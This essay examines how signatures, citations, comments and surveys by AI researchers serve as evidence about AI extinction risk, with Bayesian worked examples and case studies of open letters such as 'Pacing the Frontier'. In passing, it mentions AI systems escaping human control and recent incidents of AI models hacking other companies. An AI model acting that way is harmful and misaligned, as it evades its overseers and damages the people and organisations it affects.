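# Endorsements by researchers as evidence about AI risk

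## What counts as an endorsement, and how can it be evidence?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is, and their arguments depend on technical matters that most people cannot check, such as how training shapes what a system pursues. Most people can still see who supports what. AI researchers have signed several public statements about the risk, and they also cite one another's papers, write papers together and recommend one another's judgement.

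An endorsement is a public act by which a researcher supports a claim, a text or another researcher's judgement. The researchers and the links between them form an endorsement network. An outsider is someone who must form a view on AI risk but cannot assess the technical arguments as a specialist would. Most legislators and journalists are outsiders, as are many scientists in other fields.

The epidemiologist Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, thinks that signatures cannot settle a scientific question: "Vote counting is a faulty method of scientific inference." He adds that expert opinion sits at the bottom of the hierarchy of evidence. The philosopher Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, holds that a reliable person's assertion is itself evidence for what they assert. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Worsnip claims only that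 expert testimony should, other things being equal, make a listener more confident. Worsnip also suggests that the experts' consensus may be the only evidence that someone who cannot competently assess the data can responsibly use. How much an endorsement should count depends first on what the researcher did.

### Four kinds of link

The most visible form of endorsement is a signature on a shared statement. The law professor Josh Blackman, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Academics and Open Letters*, holds that anyone who signs a document accepts all of it, so he generally signs only what he has written. Few signatories seem to follow this standard. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019), in *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, surveyed the 854 scientists who had backed a commentary in *Nature* against "statistical significance", the practice of treating a result as real once it passes a fixed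 numerical threshold. Of the 248 who replied, 15% agreed with every word and a further 78% agreed with most of the text. About 17% had signed based on a summary. 83% thought their signatures would draw attention to the argument, and 31% thought they would make it more convincing. Fewer than a third of the signatories replied, and careful readers may have been more likely to reply, so the signatories as a whole could have read the text less carefully than these figures suggest.

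A signature is therefore fair evidence that someone accepts the main thrust of a text, but poor evidence that they agree with any particular sentence in it. For instance, the *Nature* commentary also proposed a new name for confidence intervals, and 16% of the respondents preferred the old one. In *If We Say Yes*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2024) describes open letters as either minimal statements that everyone can accept or maximal ones "that no signatory fully believes". Drafters can avoid the second outcome by keeping the text short, but then readers learn less from each signature.

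A citation is a weaker sign of endorsement. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey of 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations they had made, 54% of which reflected little or no influence from the cited work. Open criticism is also rare. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier analysis of over 750,000 references in an immunology journal, about 2% of which were negative. The other 98% do not all signal agreement, since many citations only supply background. Popularity also reinforces itself. In an experiment within the 2020 survey that showed or hid citation counts, seeing low counts made respondents think less of a paper's quality.

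A citation does not guarantee that anyone read the source, or even that the source exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found references to nonexistent works in nearly 300 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) covers 100 such references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. At a computing education conference, the count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). These numbers are too small to distort a citation count much, but in these cases authors nominally endorsed papers that don't exist.

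Co-authoring a paper is in some ways a firmer commitment, because the authors have worked together and had the chance to argue, but they may not share the paper's conclusions. For *The Hidden Research Paper* (2002), the investigator put questions to the 54 contributors to ten articles in *The Lancet*, a medical journal. The 36 who replied often disagreed about what their findings implied and how important they were, and many admitted weaknesses that the articles left out. The sample was small and purely medical, but advice to authors also allows for such disagreement. *How to build up big team science*, a guide to large collaborations, recommends that contributors keep their credit even if they reject some of the conclusions, and *Ten simple rules for leading a many-author non-empirical paper* suggests seeking agreement on general principles where authors differ on details.

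Even a sole author may not believe a paper's conclusions. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright 2021) gives the example of the physicist William Henry Bragg, who defended the theory that X-rays consist of material particles from 1907 to 1912. In a private letter of 1910, he called it the best model available and wrote that he had "no right to claim more". Dang and Bright think Bragg behaved properly, because science needs people to put forward ideas worth testing before the evidence favours them. They hold what scientists tell policymakers and the public to a different standard. If they are right, a technical paper describing how an AI system might escape control could be a proposal for further study, and an outsider should not treat it as its authors' considered forecast. A letter to governments is closer to testimony, though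 the survey of the *Nature* signatories suggests that scientists do not always sign with that much care.

A researcher who vouches for a colleague is endorsing a person, and can call that colleague's judgement on AI risk excellent while having no opinion about the risk. A researcher who defers goes further, adopting or moving towards a view because the colleague holds it. The resulting belief may be entirely sincere, but the researcher need not have looked at the evidence. Worsnip points out that checking someone's track record requires an independent way of finding out which of their past pronouncements were true. Fellow researchers often have one for experiments and proofs, but nobody has one for a catastrophe that has not happened, so praise for someone's technical record only partly supports trusting their forecasts.

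### Three kinds of claim

It also matters what the researcher endorsed. A researcher can make a factual claim that an AI catastrophe has some probability, a priority claim that the risk deserves more attention than it gets, or a policy claim that a particular measure is right. One text can include all three. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which makes the factual claim that there is "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It then states a need for time to deal with emerging risks, which is roughly a priority claim, and ends with a policy claim, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing development.

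Other statements make one kind of claim explicitly and leave the rest unstated. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) says that reducing that risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This implies a factual claim, that the risk is not negligible, but the statement contains no number. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign in good conscience, and an outsider could not tell them apart. The difference matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes, learning that well-placed people agree with a belief should raise one's confidence only if they are more confident in it than one already was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has no reason to raise that estimate on learning that an expert puts it at 2%.

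The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, leads with a policy claim. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The statement had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported on it.

Technical expertise helps most with the factual claim, but even there it is not enough, because whether a dangerous system leads to catastrophe also depends on companies, armies and governments. Ioannidis saw the same gap in petitions about covid-19, where specialists in infection might know little about economics. To rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war, a researcher has to know something about those risks too, and has to weigh different kinds of harm, which is not a technical skill. Worsnip gives the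 example of an economist who knows which policies maximise national output but has no special authority on whether to maximise it. Policy claims also depend on law and diplomacy, so a machine learning researcher who is an excellent judge of whether a system is controllable may be only an ordinary judge of whether a treaty would hold.

Another reason not to infer a belief about probability from a policy endorsement is that people may have to act before they have settled what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement, but she still has to do something, and while she hesitates she is in effect choosing not to operate. A researcher who is very unsure about AI risk is in the same position and may back a measure as a precaution. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee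 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the July 2026 text because people could support preparing to act without taking any particular view of the dangers. Conversely, some people who expect disaster reject a proposed measure as useless.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, makes it possible to put these differences into numbers. It is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has a probability of 5%, there is one chance in twenty that it is true, and the odds are 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

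odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose an outsider puts the odds that some claim about AI is true at 1 to 19, or 5%. A researcher then endorses the claim. The outsider thinks this researcher would endorse it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.35 if it is false. The endorsement is therefore 0.7 / 0.35 = 2 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds double to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 2,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true and 1,900 false. The researcher would endorse 70 of the true ones and 665 of the false ones, so 70 of the 735 endorsed claims, or about 9.5%, would be true.

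The endorsement has nearly doubled the probability, and the claim is still very likely false. Both facts are easy to lose sight of when the endorser is famous. The example also shows what a refusal would mean. If the researcher considers the claim and declines to endorse it, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, and the probability falls to roughly 2.4%. (This assumes that the outsider knows the researcher was asked. Silence from someone who never saw the text is worth much less.)

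Suppose the researcher would endorse the claim with certainty whether it is true or false, perhaps out of loyalty to whoever drafted the text. The ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, the odds stay at 1 to 19, and the outsider learns nothing. The same goes for any endorsement that is equally probable either way. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio, so a reluctant endorser can provide stronger evidence than a willing one. For example, a known sceptic might sign with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The ratio is then 10, and the sceptic's signature raises the outsider's probability from 5% to about 34%.

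Nobody can look these probabilities up, and much of the disagreement over how much evidence endorsements provide is about what the probabilities are. They also differ from claim to claim. If a researcher would support a precaution at almost any level of risk, their signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the factual claim about risk, so it is little evidence for that claim, even if it is good evidence that the precaution is sensible.

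### Conditional independence

A second endorser may justify multiplying by a second ratio, depending on how the two opinions are related.

Suppose a parent checks a child for fever with a thermometer that reads high with probability 0.9 if the child has a fever and 0.1 if not. A high reading has a likelihood ratio of 9. If an equally accurate thermometer of a different make also reads high, the parent can multiply the two ratios to get 81. If the parent instead reads the first thermometer twice, and its errors come from a fault in the instrument, the second reading will match the first whatever the child's temperature is, so the ratio stays at 9.

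Two experts' opinions are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one opinion does not help predict the other. The opinions can still be related. Two good thermometers used on the same child agree most of the time, because both respond to the child's temperature. But if a parent already knows that the child is healthy, a false high reading on one thermometer does not help predict the reading on the other. If the parent instead takes repeated readings with a single faulty thermometer, one false high reading perfectly predicts the next.

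If the outsider starts at odds of 1 to 19, two conditionally independent endorsements with a likelihood ratio of 2 each raise the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the second researcher endorses whatever the first one does, the odds rise only to 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Most real pairs of researchers probably fall in between, since agreement can come from a shared source, such as a book that both have read.

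## What does signing a statement on AI risk say about the signatory's beliefs?

AI researchers signed at least five prominent statements on AI risk between March 2023 and July 2026. The first, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence text about extinction, followed in May 2023. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in autumn 2025, and *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Someone who signed all five would have endorsed many requests but rather few claims about the danger.

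### Claims about the danger

Signatories of the pause letter, the longest of the five texts, accept that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose "profound risks" and that nobody, including the developers, can reliably control the newest systems. The drafters raise the more frightening possibilities only as questions. They ask whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. A reader can answer no to all four without thinking any of these outcomes likely. The research that the drafters cite for "profound risks" also covers different kinds of harm. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a book about machines that escape human control, while *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is a paper mostly about harms that language models already cause.

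The one-sentence statement assumes a risk of extinction but doesn't specify its source. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) think the wording suggests an AI system acting on its own. They consider people using AI recklessly or maliciously a more immediate and more likely danger.

Signatories of the red lines call state that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and could worsen many problems, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. However, they only report that "many experts" warn of losing control of AI, and a person can agree that experts say this without sharing their view. The operative sentence of the Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, makes no explicit claim about danger. An introductory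 paragraph mentions worries ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, without adopting any of them. Its signatories do imply that superintelligence is feasible enough to be worth prohibiting, and that scientists do not yet agree it would be safe.

*Pacing the Frontier* commits its signatories further, since it states the risk of losing control as their own view. On timing, it says only that the leading companies *believe* they could be close to automating AI research, which someone could accept while doubting that the companies are right. Neither the one-sentence statement nor the other four texts give a probability of catastrophe.

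### Requests

Someone who agrees with the whole pause letter thinks that companies should develop powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive. They also want a verifiable pause, a government moratorium if the companies refuse, new regulators, watermarking, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter is vague about which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4", but *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests that the limit could apply to the amount of computation in a training run.

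The statement on extinction sets a priority but proposes no policy. The call for red lines proposes an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026, without specifying the red lines. The organisers list examples on their website but add that the campaign does not endorse any of them in particular. So someone who only wants to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions could sign alongside someone who wants to outlaw chatbots that pose as people.

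The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence led to a public argument about what its signatories had asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, describes the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require a dangerously powerful global organisation. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he considered the statement basically common sense, and added that it was not a detailed policy proposal. Ball was thinking about how governments would enforce the prohibition, whereas Tegmark and Kokotajlo were endorsing a goal. Someone who sees only the list of names cannot tell whether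 a signatory had thought about enforcement.

*Pacing the Frontier* is more modest, since its signatories ask only for the tools and not yet for a slowdown.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Some signatories of the pause letter accepted very little of it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

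They signed anyway, mostly to draw attention to the subject. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, and others wanted to alert the public or push regulators to act. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Vardi, who also signed, told the interviewers that "doomsday is not upon us", but a few signatories shared the letter's concern with extinction. One of them, the software specialist James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

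The respondents agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market. The letter is therefore decent evidence that these experts thought the industry was being reckless, but poor evidence that they expected a catastrophe. The scientists who backed the *Nature* commentary on statistical significance reported much closer agreement with its text, perhaps because it dealt with a single practice in their own work.

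Signing a letter that one could not edit shows a preference for signing over not signing, which is weaker than agreement. Within days of the pause letter's release, the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, wrote that some signatories disagreed with parts of it. The institute's staff had written the text in consultation with a few experts, and everyone else first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that he had weighed the letter up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

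These findings have serious limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper as students for an MIT course, it was not peer reviewed, and they call their own sample exceptionally small and biased. Roughly three-quarters of their emails produced nothing. They give no counts for "almost none" or "a large majority". Most of the conversations also took place in late April and early May 2023, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, so some signatories may have played down views they had held more firmly in March. The individual quotations are more reliable, because the interviewees approved how the paper represented them. A handful of these quotations is enough to show that experts sometimes sign letters they largely reject, but not how often they do.

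### What a longer list of names costs

Organisers know that every extra claim can lose them signatures. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the brevity of the 2023 statement partly on the grounds that "people might object to small details". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause, but he signed the shorter statement, which did not call for a pause. The organisers of the red lines call similarly left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to drive away most of the heads of state and organisations whose support they wanted.

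*Pacing the Frontier* provoked the most detailed argument about this trade-off. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, went through the text clause by clause. He welcomed the sentence about a real risk of losing control and the admission that society might need to buy time. But he thought the opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", badly understated the problem. In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it at once.

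Soares also suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean recent incidents in which AI models had hacked other companies, while signatories would mean machines that improve themselves until they replace humanity. He would have preferred the drafters to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, including the alternative sentence, but still defended the original. He called the phrase about emerging risks "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right choice, because the word "stop" would have lost the drafters many signatures. In his view, the text is on the Pareto frontier, meaning that the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories or gained signatories without saying less. He gave no estimate of how many people would have refused to sign Soares's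 version, so the number of signatures it would have lost is a guess.

The choice may well help persuade a government to act, but it makes the signatures less informative about what signatories believe. Mowshowitz seems to want the statement to do both. He likes that the text requires no particular view of the risks, but he also thinks it shows "unmistakably" that many employees are terrified of what might happen next. The signatures alone cannot show that if people who are not terrified can comfortably sign.

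Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 100 are alarmed about AI risk, 400 are mildly worried and 500 are sceptical. If 80% of the alarmed and nobody else sign a blunt statement, it gets 80 signatures. If 90% of the alarmed, 75% of the mildly worried and 10% of the sceptics sign a mild one, it gets 90 + 300 + 50 = 440.

If 100 of the mildly worried researchers became alarmed, the blunt text would get 160 signatures, twice as many as before. The mild text would get 180 + 225 + 50 = 455, a change an outsider would hardly notice. If 200 of the mildly worried became sceptics instead, the blunt text would still get 80 signatures, but the mild text would drop to 90 + 150 + 70 = 310. The mild text is therefore better for estimating how many researchers are worried at all, and the blunt text for estimating how many are alarmed.

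A mild text can also understate what an individual signatory thinks. Soares supported the 2025 prohibition although, as Mowshowitz notes, he would have written a different statement. Someone who knew only that Soares supported the prohibition would probably underestimate how worried he is.

Knowing which statements a person rejected helps show what they believe. Ball, who had criticised the 2025 prohibition, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an OpenAI employee. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI development would ever be necessary, but that there should be a plan for doing it. Even without that explanation, his two decisions show his position fairly well. Repeated signing is less informative. Vardi also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual, but he had signed the pause letter while rejecting most of it, so his second signature is little evidence that he accepts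 any particular sentence in the call.

### Is a one-sentence text better evidence?

A signature on a very short text may be better evidence of what the signatory believes than a signature on a long letter, which can attract people who reject half of its contents. The 2023 statement is a single sentence, so nobody could accept its general message while rejecting most of its content. Some people sign short texts simply because they agree with them. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) gives agreement as his whole reason for signing "Pacing The Frontier", which is only a few paragraphs long, and he believes that the other signatories he knows are sincere.

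But signatories can misread even a single sentence. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he signed the 2023 statement although he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. In effect, he signed because he liked the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he took to mean that AI was a similar sort of risk, serious but no cause for panic. He admits that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

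Readers have interpreted the comparison very differently. Schneier called spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics "a really low bar". Lazar and colleagues took "global priority" to mean one of the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and rejected the statement on that reading.

Schneier is only one signatory and may be unusual. Lazar and colleagues, who do not report asking the signatories, suspected that most of them thought runaway AI was still a long way off, and Schneier agreed. Lazar and colleagues also argue that industry leaders who believed existing systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. The leaders did not do so, but this is weak evidence about their beliefs, since people can fear a technology and still develop it because they expect a competitor to build it anyway.

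A minimal text avoids having signatories who reject some of its clauses, but they may still understand the same words differently. It also leaves much of the interpretation to other people. The Center for AI Safety gave its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that the two risks deserve attention together, which does not mean that they are equally large. Newspapers then reported that experts had warned of extinction, and Schneier was surprised to be counted among those experts.

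### Comments in signatories' own words

Some signatories add a comment, which is usually stronger evidence of their beliefs than the signature because they chose the words themselves. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thinks people must slow it down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll writes that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, is proud to have signed but opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause (quoted by Mowshowitz).

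The difference in strength can be large. Suppose that 60% of alarmed employees would sign the text and 40% of the others would too. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the claim that its owner is alarmed, and an outsider who starts at 50% should move to 60%. Suppose also that 5% of alarmed employees would write a comment like Gao's, compared with 0.1% of the others. The comment has a ratio of 50, which takes the same outsider from 50% to about 98%. The percentages are made up, but a comment this specific is hard to explain unless the person means it. (It is evidence of what Gao believes, and he could still be wrong about AI.)

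The comments are less useful for judging what the other signatories believe. *Pacing the Frontier* has 76 comments from 1,171 signatories, or about one in fifteen, and people with strong views are probably the most likely to write one. Organisers also have little reason to display doubts. On the front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell hopes that advanced AI will not be the last event in human history, and the journalist Maria Ressa fears "epistemic chaos" and human rights violations. None of the eight comments there questions the text. Schneier published his reservations on his own blog and Vardi gave his in an interview, so anyone who wants to know what a particular signatory thinks should look beyond the petition's website.

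## How well do signatories represent AI researchers?

Early news reports on *Pacing the Frontier* led with the number of signatories. The headline of Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the first day's count, and a day later Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. These numbers mean little unless we also know how many people could have signed. A thousand signatures would show almost unanimous agreement at a company of 1,100, but only some support in a profession of half a million.

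The organisers wanted signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. University researchers are therefore missing from the list even if they strongly agree, and the list represents at best the staff of a few companies.

### Signatures and staff numbers

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026 has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff account for 533 entries, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62, which leaves 18 for all other companies. The latest total is 1,324, reported on 2 August by the software developer Simon Willison in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

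On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures from three companies by the number of staff that LinkedIn showed for each. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
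| Together | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These percentages are rough because Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, and LinkedIn profiles may be out of date. The Google signatures also include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's real share is probably below 1.9%.

The staff totals also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Some non-research staff signed, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The researchers who signed are hard to count because many entries give no job title and many others say only "Member of Technical Staff", which can mean a researcher or an engineer. The share of researchers who signed could be well above 4%. For example, if a third of the 26,259 employees were researchers and they provided 80% of the signatures, about 10% of the researchers would have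 signed.

### What silence shows

About 96% of the employees in Trask's count had not signed. Some of them presumably disagreed with the statement. Others may have disliked petitions, worried about their jobs or never seen the text. If only people who agree with a statement sign it, then:

share who agree = share who signed / probability that someone who agrees signs

If one in ten of the employees who agree signed, then 42% of the staff agree (4.2% / 0.1). If half of them signed, about 8% agree. The list fits both possibilities equally well, so the count alone shows only that at least about 4% agree. Even that minimum assumes that nobody signs a text they reject, and Vardi's signature on the pause letter shows that some people do.

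Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind's, which might mean that they are more worried, or only that those who agree with the statement are more likely to sign it. If half of the employees at each company agreed, and about 20% of that half signed at Anthropic and 4% at Google DeepMind, we would see the same figures.

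Not signing is also very weak evidence of what an individual employee thinks. If one in ten of those who agree signed, then 10,950 of the 26,259 employees agree, or 42%. Among those who didn't sign, 9,855 agree, or 39%.

Not signing a letter matters more when nearly everyone else signs. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign after it dismissed Sam Altman. If the signatures were sincere, between 90% and 100% of the staff agreed.

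For *Pacing the Frontier*, an anonymous poll would narrow the range far more than another thousand signatures. If a company picked 300 employees at random and all of them answered, the result would usually be within six percentage points of the true share. The company could also ask them whether they had seen the statement and whether they had signed it, which would measure the missing probability directly. It would also help if the organisers published how many people they had approached.

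The list's growth is a weaker clue. The list gained 190 names (17%) between 28 July and 2 August, so some supporters had not signed on the first day. If a list stops growing while the publicity continues, it has probably reached most of the people willing to sign.

### Missing prominent names

A famous person's absence can be more informative than a lesser-known person's, because the organisers probably asked them to sign. Mowshowitz thinks recruiting focused on senior staff and that far more than 4% of "the biggest names" signed, though he gives no figure.

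Suppose an outsider thinks a prominent executive would sign with probability 0.6 if they agreed and 0.05 if they did not. The likelihood ratio of their absence is 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers a 50% estimate that the executive agrees to about 30%. This is a much bigger change than for the engineer, but it depends on the assumption that executives who agree usually sign.

A leader's absence from the top of the list may not mean opposition, and for Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, it probably didn't. Neither was among the executives listed there on 28 July. But OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and the next day Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, names Hassabis in her comment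 as one of the leaders who have publicly supported being able to slow down.

Some people sign late. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist now at Safe Superintelligence, was not among the leading names on the first day, but Willison lists him as a signatory on 2 August.

Another letter from the same weeks shows how much an explanation helps readers interpret a missing signature. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, defends AI models that anyone can download and run. Willison reports that 235 companies signed it. OpenAI joined late and Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Anthropic stated that it had never advocated a ban on such models, as an outsider might have inferred from its absence. It also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the large-scale training of models on a competitor's outputs. The letter had defended distillation as a legitimate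 technique, so Anthropic may not have signed because of that one part.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

A survey avoids some of these problems because the people running it decide in advance whom to ask. They know how many people they invited, and they hear from people who disagree as well as those who agree.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited everyone they could contact who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The mean was much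 higher, at 16.2%, because some respondents gave very large probabilities.

The researchers gave these answers less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the answers are now a historical record. They still illustrate what a survey can and cannot show.

The wording of the question affected the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned another group of respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice as high, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Wording had an even larger effect on questions about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would become automatable only by 2116. These milestones are nearly the same, yet the forecasts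 for them were almost seventy years apart. Few respondents can have had a settled forecast in mind, so it would be a mistake to treat 5% as a precise estimate.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the extinction questions altogether. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction all had medians of 5% or 10%. This suggests that small changes in wording have little effect on the answers, but it only partly answers Dietterich's objection, since all four questions ask for the probability of a catastrophe.

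### Who did not answer?

The other dispute is about the 85% who did not take part. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts makes a fairly good case that this effect was limited. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid participants so that people without a special interest in the subject would also take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace also found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it is unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the result.

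This check cannot reveal the views of sceptics who refused to take part because they considered such forecasts silly. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be around 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this is too high. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a probability of at least 10%. Even if the poll were right and none of the missing sceptics thought such outcomes at all likely, including them would only lower the 38% to about 35%.

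More pessimistically, if researchers who gave such high probabilities were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 17% instead of 38%. So non-response could change the result a great deal, but only an implausibly large bias would make this level of concern rare. The range of 17% to 38% is still narrower than the 8% to 42% from the signatures.

Some groups that were less likely to respond also held different views, though not all in the same direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

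### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote the FAQ. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers the same year and published the results as *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026). They avoided probabilities, which they think hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and asked people to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. About 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

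This is consistent with the earlier survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But one might expect someone who had thought hard about a 5% chance of everyone dying to mention it first. The low figure is therefore some evidence that many researchers who give such probabilities do not take them entirely seriously.

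The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put another 4% in a separate category for alignment and control, meaning worries about whether AI will do what people want, and used smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. RAI UK acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Together, the five categories make up at most about 12% of responses, so these worries are still the main concern of a minority.

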